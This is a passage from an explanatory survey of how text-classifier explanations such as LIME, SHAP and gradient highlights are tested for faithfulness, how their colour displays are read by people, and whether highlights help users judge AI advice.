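Some models also have a strong default answer. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, describe a classifier of personal attacks on Wikipedia that outputs "no attack" even for an empty text. For a harmless comment that ends "have a good one", highlighting nothing gives almost perfect sufficiency, because removing all the text lowers the probability by only 0.03. They correct for this by dividing each measure by the fall in probability from the full text to an empty one. The linear classifier gives an empty text a probability of 0.50, a fall of 0.25 from the full Spielberg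 sentence. The comprehensiveness of "shine" then becomes 0.18 / 0.25, or about 0.70, and its sufficiency becomes 0.24. The corrected numbers are easier to compare across models, but they depend on the model's response to an empty text, which may be the most unusual input it could receive.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in a set of photographs with a neutral colour. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the fall had come from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than from lost information.

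Their solution, ROAR (remove and retrain), removes the inputs that an explanation method ranks highest from every training and test example, then trains a new model. If the new model does much worse than one trained after random removals, the ranking was good. To check the procedure, they created data with sixteen inputs, four of them informative, and tested the worst possible ranking, which placed the twelve useless inputs first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it did not fall until 75% of the inputs were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

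Retraining also has a weakness, because it tests a different model from the one being explained. If "Prozac" and "antidepressant" usually appear together, the original model might use only "Prozac", and a faithful method would rank that word first. Once that word is removed, the new model can learn to use "antidepressant" and perform just as well, so ROAR would give a correct explanation a poor result. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, reduced this problem by working in rounds. They masked some top-ranked words, retrained the model, scored the remaining words again and masked more. They tested four explanation methods on eight text datasets and found that a method's faithfulness depended on both the model and the task. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that ROAR also has a persistent bias in favour of blurry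 attributions.

### Models that expect missing words

Another solution is to train the model on text with missing words. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) did this with RoBERTa for each classification task. In half of the training examples, they replaced a random share of the words, anywhere from none to all, with a mask symbol. They left the other half intact so that the model would still learn the ordinary task. Researchers can then run the deletion test on the model that people will actually use, with a kind of text it has seen in training.

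Performance on ordinary text did not fall on any of 16 datasets, but training took up to about twice as long and was sometimes unstable on one set of artificial tasks. When every word was masked, the new model did about as well as always picking the most common class, while a conventionally trained model did worse. In a statistical check of the models' internal states, masked text consistently registered as normal only for the new models, except on a few datasets when every word was masked.

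To test an explanation method, Madsen and colleagues masked the highest-ranked words in steps, recalculated the scores after each step and compared the loss of performance with that from random masking. On their scale, 0% is no better than random, and 100% means that performance falls immediately to its level with every word masked. These are the scores on sentences from film reviews:

| Method | Strength only | Strength and direction |
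|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 40% | – |
| Gradient multiplied by embedding | 24% | −12% |
| Integrated gradients | 45% | 106% |
| Occlusion | 55% | 171% |
| Search for the most damaging order | – | 187% |

A method that identifies the direction of each word's effect can remove the supporting words first and leave the opposing ones, which pushes the model towards the wrong label and can raise the score above 100%. When the methods rank words by strength of effect alone, occlusion is only moderately ahead of gradients. The search scores highest because it directly optimises the removal order for the test, so its score is better treated as an estimate of what is achievable than as independent evidence of faithfulness.

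The drawback is that the developer has to train the model this way from the start. Madsen and colleagues did not measure how faithful occlusion is for a conventionally trained RoBERTa, because they consider the test invalid for such a model. A developer who needs explanations and controls the training has little reason not to use this method, given its small downside.

### Planting a known answer

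Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, created models whose decisive words they knew. They added two artificial tokens to the vocabulary and inserted them into copies of real texts, with labels that depended only on the tokens. They tried three kinds of shortcut:

- The presence of a single token determines the label.
- A token determines the label only if a third special token is also present.
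- The order of two tokens determines the label.

The altered copies made each dataset 20% larger. For two-token shortcuts, the researchers also inserted single tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone would not be enough to predict the label.

They then checked that the models had learned the shortcut. On new texts with planted tokens, models trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, no better than chance. Nothing else in those texts predicted the label, so a faithful method should rank the planted tokens first.

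The table shows what share of the planted tokens in film review sentences each method placed at the top of its ranking. The LSTM is an older kind of neural network that processes words in sequence.

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Average of the gradient's components | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
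| Gradient multiplied by embedding | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LIME with 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Gradient length, one of the simplest methods, was almost perfect for BERT in this test, scoring at least 0.87 in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Some researchers had dismissed it because it gives no direction. For the LSTM, it typically found only one token of a pair. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding gave excellent results on the LSTM but poor ones on BERT, so a developer can't assume that a method that worked on one network will work on another.

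Small changes in settings also affected the results. Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking its length reduced BERT's result from 0.99 to 0.41. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another group, which used averages, found only 12–13% of single-token shortcuts in the same film-review data. Changing the baseline for integrated gradients from zeros to mask symbols raised the score from 0.29 to 0.71.

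In an ordinary film-review sentence containing "eastwood", gradient length ranked the name highest of all the words, integrated gradients ranked it in the middle, and LIME ranked it lowest. A developer who suspected the model of using a shortcut like "Spielberg" could have found support for or against that suspicion, depending on the method. The tests with planted shortcuts give a reason to check gradient length's ranking first if the model is BERT.

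These results don't prove that the gradient is right about "eastwood". The planted tokens completely determined the label, whereas a director's name is only one of many words in a review that can affect the prediction. Bastings and colleagues also report only one training run for each setting. Madsen and colleagues object that results from altered data may not carry over to the original model and dataset. Still, a method that misses a decisive planted token is a poor choice for finding subtler shortcuts. Developers can repeat the test with their own data and the kind of shortcut they are worried about.

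The planted tests and the masking tests seem to disagree about gradient length, which scored only 40% on film reviews under masking, because they measure different abilities. The planted tests check whether the decisive words rank at the top, which is what someone looking for a shortcut needs. The masking tests depend on the order of all the words, and they favor methods that account for the direction of each word's effect.

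### Changing the features inside a network

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies a similar idea inside GPT-2. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, splits the model's internal state into 32,768 features. The researchers trained small classifiers to predict a film review's sentiment from these features and used SHAP to score each feature. They then raised individual features inside GPT-2 and measured how this changed its preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.

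Across 116 features, the size of the SHAP score correlated with the size of the measured effect at 0.26 for a linear classifier and 0.28 for a small neural network. For the direction of the effect, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, neither clearly different from zero. SHAP and two gradient methods agreed with one another much better than they agreed with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is weak evidence that any of them shows what the model used.

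But the poor match may not be due to a flaw in SHAP, which explained the small classifiers, while the interventions measured GPT-2's behaviour. The researchers chose this deliberately because they wanted to know which features mattered to the language model. The SHAP scores for the linear classifier are exact, so they can be perfectly faithful to that classifier and still fail to predict what GPT-2 does. The result is mainly a warning against presenting an explanation of a small classifier as an account of the larger model beneath it.

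The researchers also added sentiment to 100 sentences and deleted it from 100, then checked whether the scores identified the features that had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 for additions and 0.52 for deletions. Missing evidence therefore seems much harder to attribute. Highlighted explanations have the same difficulty because they can only colour words that are in the text.

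### Does debiasing make explanations less faithful?

*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) used sufficiency to study a side effect of debiasing. Its classifier, LegalBERT, predicts which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights an applicant alleges a state has violated. The researchers added a training penalty meant to weaken stereotypes about how warm or competent different groups are. The penalty pushed apart the model's internal representations of words with opposite meanings on those two dimensions.

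Over five training runs, the penalty barely affected accuracy and did not reduce the differences in predictions between groups. But the sufficiency of the SHAP highlights got worse in every run:

| Share of tokens kept | Sufficiency without the penalty | Sufficiency with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.129 | 0.160 |
| 5% | 0.128 | 0.170 |
| 10% | 0.128 | 0.180 |

Comprehensiveness hardly changed. Pairing the same words at random had a similar effect, raising sufficiency from 0.123 to 0.162 with 5% of the tokens kept, so the stereotypes did not cause the change. The results support El Kacemi and colleagues' conclusion that a change in explanation scores is not evidence of a change in fairness, and that auditors have to measure fairness directly.

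The claim that the explanations became less faithful is weaker. Without the penalty, sufficiency was almost the same whether the test kept 1% or 10% of the tokens (about 5 or 51 in a 512-token document). If the highlighted words drove the prediction, keeping ten times as many should have brought the output closer to the original. The test replaces all the other tokens with mask symbols, so the score may mostly reflect how LegalBERT responds to those symbols. With the penalty, sufficiency even got worse as the test kept more highlighted words. Training with the penalty may have changed how the model responds to masks without making the explanations any less faithful.

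The SHAP scores were also rough, because each calculation used only 128 altered copies to score up to 512 tokens. Integrated gradients, which doesn't use such copies, showed a change in the same direction, but El Kacemi and colleagues tested those highlights with masks too. They leave open whether the model's reasoning changed and suggest measures that don't use masking. Training both versions on partly masked text, as Madsen and colleagues did, would be another way to test this.

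### Human-marked evidence as a yardstick

Many researchers compare a model's highlights with words that people marked as evidence, although this measures only how plausible the highlights seem to people. The method is convenient because people need to mark a dataset only once and researchers don't have to alter any texts.

Results from DeYoung and colleagues show that agreement with human-marked evidence can be misleading. Attention matched the human marks better than gradients or LIME on five of the seven datasets, but it had the worst comprehensiveness of the three on all seven. On film reviews, LIME scored 0.280 for agreement with the human marks, barely above the 0.259 for a random ranking, while attention scored 0.417. Yet the comprehensiveness of LIME's highlights was 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random words. A developer who chose a method by its agreement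 with people would have picked attention. LIME has an advantage in deletion tests, but gradients don't, and they also had higher comprehensiveness than attention on every dataset.

Carton and colleagues ran the deletion tests on human-marked evidence, using six datasets and four kinds of model, and found that it often does badly. On five of the six datasets, the human highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa, generally the most accurate model, than for logistic regression or random forests, an older method based on decision trees. Removing the highlights lowered RoBERTa's probability by an average of 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the dataset.

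Some failures occurred because the annotators had not marked all the relevant words. One Wikipedia comment contained two insults, but they had marked only one. Removing the marked insult lowered the probability of "attack" by 0.001, because the other insult was still there. In a fact-checking example about when an album came out, they had not marked the album's title. Keeping only the marked words lowered the probability by 0.995, because the model could not confirm the claim without the title.

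In another example, the task was to determine whether "The man is laying down on the couch" contradicts a sentence in which a man sits on a couch. The annotators marked "sits" and "laying", which is all a person would need. Removing the two words lowered the probability of the model's answer by 0.999, so they were essential. But keeping only those words lowered it by 0.998. Carton and colleagues count this as a failure of the measure, because the marked words justify the answer and the model hadn't learned the rule that connects them. As a test of faithfulness, however, the measure may have worked, since this model needed more of the text than a person would. The test also can't show whether the model hadn't learned the rule or had learned it but couldn't apply it to two isolated words.

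## How scores become colours and how people read them

Deletion tests and planted shortcuts check a method's scores, but the reader of a highlight display sees colours. Turning scores into colours involves several decisions, and even if each one is reasonable, the reader can misunderstand what the model used.

### From a list of scores to a coloured text

Many models split words into pieces, so "unhappy" may have one score for "un" and another for "happy". The display can colour the pieces separately or add their scores and colour the whole word. Adding lets opposite scores cancel, so pieces with −0.9 and +0.8 would leave the word almost blank. Google's Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT) colours the pieces when it uses gradients but whole words when it uses LIME. LIT's *Salience Maps for Text* warns that the two results are often not comparable for this reason.

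Long texts may need scores merged into larger units. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes an extension of LIT for people who write long prompts for language models. The extension adds up the scores within each word, sentence or paragraph and rescales the colours to fit the totals. Suppose one sentence has twenty words that score 0.1 each and another has two words that score 0.9 each. The totals are 2.0 and 1.8, so the long sentence gets the darker colour, although its average score is a ninth of the other's. It also covers far more of the screen. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that long segments will look more important than their scores imply, but in informal use they found the important segments easy to spot. The bias towards long segments should be strongest with gradient length, one of the two scoring methods they offer,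 because its scores are never negative, so extra words can only raise the total.

The software may then hide small scores. LIME shows no more words than the developer asks for. According to its documentation, by default it selects them by one procedure if the limit is six or fewer and by another if the limit is higher. Raising the limit from six to seven can therefore change more than one highlighted word. An unhighlighted word may have had no effect on the model, or it may have narrowly missed being selected.

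To turn scores into shades, the display can give full colour to the largest score in the text and shade the rest in proportion, or it can use the same range for every text. DIANNA, a Python package of explanation methods, uses a fixed range of −1 to 1 unless the developer changes it. Scaling to the text makes differences between its words easy to see, but a review whose strongest word scores 0.3 then looks as decisive as one whose strongest word scores 3. In a growing history of posts, one new post with a very high score would make all the earlier posts fade. A fixed range avoids both problems, but everything looks pale if the range is too wide, and all the strong words look the same if it is too narrow.

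The last decisions concern direction. The developer chooses which class to explain and whether to show the evidence against it. The scores for the Spielberg sentence could produce either of these displays:

| Word | Score for "positive" | Scaled to the text, both directions shown | Fixed range of −5 to 5, only supporting evidence shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spielberg | +1.5 | green, 100% strength | green, 30% strength |
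| dull | −1.2 | red, 80% strength | blank |
| shine | +0.8 | green, 53% strength | green, 16% strength |

The first display shows strong evidence both for and against a positive verdict. The second shows only weak evidence for it, and a reader could not guess from this display that "dull" had mattered at all. Both displays shade the words in exact proportion to the scores they show, so neither contains an error.

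### What LIME, SHAP and LIT show by default

Three widely used tools make these decisions differently:

| | LIME | SHAP text plot | LIT salience maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a colour | Words | Tokens, or chunks of several tokens | Word pieces for gradients, words for LIME |
| Colours | Orange for one class, blue for the other, in two-class tasks | Red raises the output, blue lowers it | Green for the class, red against it, or purple if the scores have no direction |
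| Exact scores | In bar charts | Hidden until the user clicks on the text | Shown when the user points at the text |
| Class explained | Every class that has an explanation, on the full page | Whichever output the developer supplies | The one in the input's label field, which the user can change |

SHAP's *text plot* and LIT use red in opposite ways. In SHAP's sentiment example, red marks words that make the review more positive, whereas in LIT it marks words that count against the class. Someone who switched between them without reading the legend would read the colours backwards.

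The class being explained can also differ from the one the reader expects. LIME's functions for printing a list of words or drawing a single bar chart use class 1 unless the developer names another. If class 1 is "positive" and the model labelled the review negative, the words with positive scores are those that counted against the model's label. LIT's *Components and Features* states that the class to explain comes from a label field in the input. If that field contains the correct label and the model made a mistake, green would mark evidence for a class the model did not choose. Being able to choose the class is useful, since a developer may want to know what would have led the model to the right answer, but the display needs to name the class.

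SHAP's plot groups several tokens into one chunk if they interact strongly, or if the explainer saved computation by not testing them separately. In one of the sample reviews, the highest-scoring chunk has 82 tokens and a total score of 1.306, an average of 0.016 per token. Clicking on the chunk shows its total score and number of tokens, but the plot cannot show whether the score comes from one decisive word or dozens of weak ones.

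SHAP scales the colours to the text by default when it plots only one, but uses a shared range when it plots several together. The same review can therefore look different depending on which others the developer plots with it. The developer can also set the maximum by hand. Above the text, SHAP draws a bar with red segments for the parts of the text that push the output up and blue segments for those that push it down. According to the documentation, this bar gives much more quantitative information than the colouring.

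### How people judge a coloured word

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people read coloured words as intended. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences each, taken from online reviews and coloured supposedly to show a sentiment model's explanations. The crowdworkers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important), for a total of 7,500 ratings.

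There was no model behind the colours. The researchers gave every word a random score, shaded it in red accordingly, and drew new scores for each participant. Long words were therefore no redder on average than short ones, and no real model's habits could be mistaken for the readers'. The researchers then fitted a statistical model whose main part has the form

rating = f₁(colour) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + the participant's own tendency

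where each f is a curve estimated from the ratings. If people went by colour alone, all the curves except the first would be flat.

Colour had by far the largest effect, so the crowdworkers did broadly understand the display. But several other curves were not flat:

- Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters, then fell.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than mildly positive ones.
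- A word got a lower rating when more of the other words in its sentence were redder.
- Ratings drifted upwards over the 150 sentences.

Some participants' comments help explain these results. One gave a red full stop a rating of 3 because they could not see why punctuation would matter. Others rated a word by comparing its shade with the rest of the sentence. Some treated a very pale word as having no colour, although its score was only slightly lower than that of a visibly pink word.

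Some of these effects may reflect sound reasoning rather than misreading. The question was about the model, and someone who knows that sentiment models usually react to words like "horrible" has reason to doubt a display that colours the full stop instead. In this experiment the doubt was justified because the colours meant nothing. With a faithful display, the same doubt would lead people to reject true information. In SHAP's example of a favourable film review, the highest-scoring word is "But", at 2.49, ahead of "lovable" at 2.385 and "impressive" at 2.222. "But" is short and expresses no sentiment, so many readers would probably pick one of the adjectives as the main reason for the verdict.

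### Which effects recur

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, who rated 3,750 words in sentences that a model had supposedly fact-checked. The scores were again random. In a third experiment, 60 new crowdworkers read English reviews with integrated-gradients scores from a real sentiment model. They saw 50 sentences in each of three display styles, so only 3,000 of the 9,000 ratings were for ordinary colouring.

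Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, ran two more experiments with sentences from Wikipedia. They analysed ratings from 64 crowdworkers who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP scores from a real model. Together, the five experiments give a better idea of which effects to expect elsewhere:

| Property, apart from the word's own colour | Experiments with a significant effect |
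|---|---|
| Word length | 5 of 5 |
| How many sentences the person had already rated | 4 of 5 |
| Rank of the word's colour within its sentence | 3 of 5 |
| Grammatical role | 3 of 5 |
| Sentence length | 2 of 5 |
| Capital letters | 2 of 5 |
| Position in the sentence | 1 of 5 |
| How common the word is | 1 of 5 |
| Strength of sentiment | 1 of 2 |

Jacovi and colleagues report reproducing the effect of capital letters with both SHAP and random scores, but their detailed results for SHAP give a p-value of 0.71, far from significant. The table therefore counts only their experiment with random scores. Neither experiment reproduced the effect of sentence length.

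Word length is the most reliable of these effects, though the pattern varied. In German, where words tend to be longer, ratings levelled off at about 15 characters instead of falling after eight.

In the German results, a word in full capitals gained 1.91 on the statistical model's underlying scale, and a word with only an initial capital gained 0.41. Neighbouring ratings were about 1.7 apart on that scale, so full capitals raised a word's rating by about one point out of seven and an initial capital by about a quarter of a point. The estimate for full capitals is very uncertain, with a standard error of 0.96. Because German capitalises every noun, even a quarter of a point could bias readers' impressions towards nouns.

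### The influence of neighbouring words

Jacovi and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the colour of one word affects how important people judge the next word to be. If a display colours "New" strongly and "York" weakly, a reader may see one name and give both words the same importance. The researchers found such phrases by combining grammatical analysis with a measure of how often two words occur together.

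When the colours came from random scores, a word with a middling shade seemed more important if the word to its left was more strongly coloured and the two formed a phrase. A more strongly coloured neighbour that wasn't part of the same phrase made a word seem less important than its own colour implied.

With SHAP scores, only the right-hand neighbour within a phrase had a significant effect. A more strongly coloured neighbour raised the ratings of pale words but lowered those of words with a medium shade. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that the results differ because a real model's scores for adjacent words depend on each other. Some effects in the first experiment were only just significant, with p-values of 0.038 and 0.049. The experiments are good evidence that neighbouring colours can matter, which is all the researchers claim, but they don't provide a way to predict how a particular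 neighbour will change a reader's judgement.

### Bar charts and corrected colours

Schuff and colleagues' third experiment compared ordinary colouring with two alternatives. One replaces the colours with a bar for each word. The bars have their own space, separate from the text, so a long word gets no more ink than a short one. The top and bottom of that space mark the highest and lowest possible scores. Course slides from Stanford already gave a general reason to expect bars to work better, ranking length second and colour saturation eighth among thirteen ways to represent a quantity.

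With bars, word length no longer affected ratings. The larger coloured area of long words is therefore a more likely cause of the effect than a belief that long words matter more to a model, because that belief should have raised ratings with bars too. Bars did not remove the influence of a word's rank within its sentence, although the researchers had expected the fixed reference points to do so. Ratings were also about 0.4 points lower overall than with ordinary colouring.

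The other alternative keeps the colours but changes their strength to offset the expected errors. It uses the statistical model from the first experiment, which predicts the perceived importance u of a word from its score s and its other properties. The predicted error is

b = u(s, this word in this sentence) − u(s, a neutral reference word)

The software makes a word paler if b is positive, because people are likely to overrate it, and darker if b is negative. Changing one word's shade alters the ranks of the others, so the software goes through the sentence repeatedly, making smaller adjustments each time.

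This removes 95% of the predicted error in one published example, "Great people!", and 76% in another, "Rubbish", but the same statistical model produced both the corrections and these figures. The test with people was much less encouraging. Schuff and colleagues report that the upward drift over time disappeared, but it was not significant with ordinary colouring in this experiment either, so there may have been little to remove. The effect of word length changed shape but was just as distorting as before, and ratings rose by about 0.7 points overall.

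One reason may be the neutral reference word. The researchers sampled random combinations of properties and chose the one with the median predicted rating. The resulting word has 24.6 characters, but the statistical model was fitted only to words of fewer than 20, so the corrections depend on a prediction for a word longer than any in the model's data.

Even after a successful correction, the shades would no longer be proportional to the scores, so two words with equal scores could have different colours. A reader who checked the exact numbers would find that they didn't match the colours. The correction also suits an average reader, but Schuff and colleagues think that effects such as the influence of sentiment vary from person to person and would need individual adjustment.

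### Design choices that the evidence supports

A faithful list of scores can still leave the reader with a false belief, for example that "lovable" mattered more than "But". The best-supported remedy is to show bars or numbers as well as colours when the reader has to compare words. Bars for every word would be impractical in a hospital record of 1,700 tokens, but a display could use colour to show where the evidence is and bars for the few strongest words. LIME already puts bar charts next to the text. Schuff and colleagues tested bars without colours, so the benefit may not hold when the reader sees both.

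The experiments also give some support for practising with a display. Ratings rose during four of the five experiments, and in the German one they levelled off about halfway through. Schuff and colleagues suggest that anyone using such displays to audit a model should look at enough predictions to get past this early rise. A moderator's first few judgements with a new display may be a poor guide to how they will read it later.

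The case for colouring phrases as units is weaker. Doing so would remove the conflict between "New" and "York", and τ-SS3 and SHAP's text plot already do it for some phrases. But a phrase covers more of the screen than a word, which could make it look more important, and neither group of researchers tested phrase-level colouring.

Readers who compare texts need a colour range shared across those texts, because otherwise the same shade can stand for very different scores. A range scaled to a single text works better for finding the strongest words in it. The influence of rank suggests that people compare words within a sentence whichever range the display uses, so a shared range may not be enough unless the display also gives the text's overall score. Naming the class and explaining the colours in a legend takes little effort and prevents the worst error, mistaking evidence against a verdict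 for evidence in its favour.

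## What users do with highlighted explanations

Even a reader who interprets every colour correctly can make a worse decision because of the display. Researchers who test whether highlights help measure four different outcomes:

- stated trust, which is how much users say they trust the model or value its explanations
- agreement, which is how often users' decisions match the model's predictions
- joint accuracy, which is how often users decide correctly with the model's help
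- understanding, which is whether users can predict what the model will do or find its faults

Trust and agreement can both rise while decisions get worse. Suppose a moderator sorts 100 posts into abusive and acceptable, with advice from a classifier that is right about 80 of them:

| Display | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Agreement | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
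| Label only | 72 | 8 | 80% | 84% |
| Label and highlights | 76 | 14 | 90% | 82% |

The highlights persuade the moderator to accept ten more predictions, but six of those are wrong.

When the classifier is much more accurate than the person, agreeing with it more often improves their joint accuracy, because most of the extra advice the person accepts will be right. Anything that makes the advice more persuasive would have the same benefit, so a rise in joint accuracy doesn't prove that the highlights explained anything.

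### Advice from a much better model

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked crowdworkers to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones that other crowdworkers had written. A linear classifier was 87% accurate on the same 320 reviews. Each condition had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for every correct answer. The display highlighted the ten words with the largest weights in blue, using darker shades for larger weights. It didn't show which class a word supported, because that would have revealed the prediction in conditions that didn't show the predicted label.

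| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Review and predicted label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one deceptive | 69.7% |
| Label and highlights | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Highlights without a label helped only slightly. That gain may have come from the practice examples, one of which was a deceptive review with "my" highlighted many times. One participant reported using this as a rule.

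Adding highlights to the label raised participants' accuracy by 10.6 points. Participants who saw both agreed with the classifier 78.7% of the time. Since there were only two possible answers, this rate and their accuracy imply that they followed about 79% of its right predictions and 74% of its wrong ones. If they had accepted 78.7% of its predictions at random, they would have been right about 71% of the time. The highlights therefore seem to have raised accuracy mainly by getting people to follow the classifier more often, and hardly at all by helping them see when it was wrong.

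Lai and Tan also found that participants agreed with the classifier more often when falsely told it was about 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, than when given no accuracy figure. The increase largely disappeared when participants were also told that the classifier was "correct 5 out of 10 times".

### When people are as good as the model

Bansal, Wu and colleagues noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that earlier experiments, including Lai and Tan's, had mostly used models far more accurate than their participants. Explanations had improved people's decisions in those experiments, but the model alone would have done better still. For their own experiment, they chose 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews on which a RoBERTa classifier was right 84% of the time, about as often as people. Around 100 crowdworkers in each condition judged whether reviews were positive or negative.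 Some saw only the classifier's label and confidence, while others also saw highlights from LIME.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the classifier's label and confidence, they reached 89%, better than either the people or the classifier alone. When they also saw highlights, they reached 88%, which was not significantly different. Highlights brought no significant improvement on the book reviews either, and written explanations brought none on a third task, which used questions from a law school admission test.

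On beer reviews, highlighting the evidence for the predicted class made participants more accurate when the classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Averaging hid these opposite effects. On book reviews, however, participants who saw highlights were about 5% more accurate when the classifier was wrong than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see the classifier's mistakes on book reviews and learned to rely on it less. Participants found out after every answer whether they had been right. Moderators and clinicians seldom do, so they may take longer to learn to rely on a classifier less.

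The researchers tried to reduce over-reliance by highlighting evidence for both classes whenever the classifier's confidence fell below about 89%. Participants then agreed with its uncertain predictions less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting a prediction evidently doesn't improve accuracy if the user can't work out the right answer.

They also replaced LIME's highlights with short phrases that one of the researchers had picked as convincing evidence. On the beer reviews, 53% of participants rated these explanations useful, compared with 38% for LIME's, but accuracy did not change significantly. Participants therefore preferred highlights based on a person's reading of the review rather than on the classifier.

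### Highlights compared with written reasons

The experiments above used older classifiers. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested advice from GPT-4, which gave a label and, as self-explanations, a written reason and highlights. The participants, 47 trained tutors and 48 crowdworkers, judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, meaning for effort rather than ability. Each participant judged 20 tutor replies with each of five displays, and GPT-4's advice was wrong on four of every 20.

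| Display | Accuracy, tutors | Accuracy, crowdworkers | Errors where GPT-4 was wrong, tutors | Errors where GPT-4 was wrong, crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 69.6% | 71.4% | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Label | 70.3% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Label and highlights | 70.7% | 76.2% | 65.4% | 79.2% |
| Label and reasons | 72.6% | 74.8% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Label, highlights and reasons | 72.9% | 76.8% | 71.8% | 83.9% |

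Neither kind of explanation had a significant effect on accuracy, which agrees with Bansal and colleagues' result. Anyone who followed GPT-4 every time would have scored 80%, more than either group scored with any display. Written reasons made people significantly more likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. Highlights had no significant effect on whether people accepted right or wrong advice, unlike in the beer reviews. With only four wrong pieces of advice per display, though, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

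Tutors rejected more correct advice than crowdworkers did. With highlights, for example, tutors misjudged 20.2% of the replies that GPT-4 had judged correctly, compared with 9.9% for crowdworkers. Chen and colleagues describe this as experts relying too little on AI. But without advice, the tutors were no more accurate than the crowdworkers, and their average age was 22, so the comparison provides little evidence of how people who know more than the model would use its highlights.

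### Why measures of reliance conflict

The last two columns of the table show Chen and colleagues' measure of over-reliance. It counts everyone who gives a wrong answer after wrong advice, including people who would have made the same mistake alone. Such people were common, since participants got more than half of these replies wrong when they had no advice.

Raees and Papangelis found this traditional approach in ten of the 22 experiments they reviewed. Another ten asked participants for an answer before showing the advice, then counted only cases where the first answer and the advice differed in correctness. Those experiments report two rates:

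relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

An experiment on planning meals for people with diabetes, which did not involve text classification, shows how much the choice matters. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, had 108 people answer 20 questions each, first alone and then with AI advice but no explanation. These are the results for the questions on which the advice was wrong:

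| First answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 109 | 94 |
| Wrong | 19 | 264 |

Over-reliance was 74% (358 of 486) by the traditional measure. But when the advice was wrong, participants changed only 94 of their 203 initially right answers to wrong ones (46%), so relative self-reliance was 54%. Two research groups could therefore report over-reliance of 74% or 46% for the same behaviour. When the advice was right, participants corrected 200 of their 481 initially wrong answers, so relative AI reliance was 42%.

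Relative self-reliance comes closer to measuring the effect of the advice, but it leaves out people who were wrong at first and became surer because the model agreed with them. Two of the reviewed experiments used a third approach, which counts these cases as "detrimental reliance". Asking for a first answer may also change behaviour, because people who have committed to an answer may be slower to switch. Moderators often see a post and its label together, so results from experiments that ask for a first answer may not apply to them.

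Raees and Papangelis list explanations based on feature scores, which include highlights, among the interventions that had no effect on appropriate reliance. Interfaces that made users think before accepting advice did better.

### Predicting what the model will do

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its output, including its mistakes. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics to predict the outputs of models. One model classified sentences from film reviews, and another used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers chose items so that the model was wrong on half of them, which meant participants couldn't do well simply by giving the correct answer.

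In one test, participants studied 16 examples and then predicted the model's output on new ones. In the other, they saw an input with the model's prediction and then predicted its output after some of the words or details changed. Participants took each test first without explanations and then with them. For some, the explanation was LIME's five highest-scoring words and their numerical weights.

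LIME raised users' accuracy on the income data by 11.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 8.8. On film reviews, the gain was 1.0 point from a baseline of about 63%, with a margin of 9.6, so the true effect could be a useful gain or a harmful loss. None of the five explanation methods clearly helped on film reviews. Across both kinds of data, a method that showed a similar training example improved users' predictions about altered inputs by 9.5 points.

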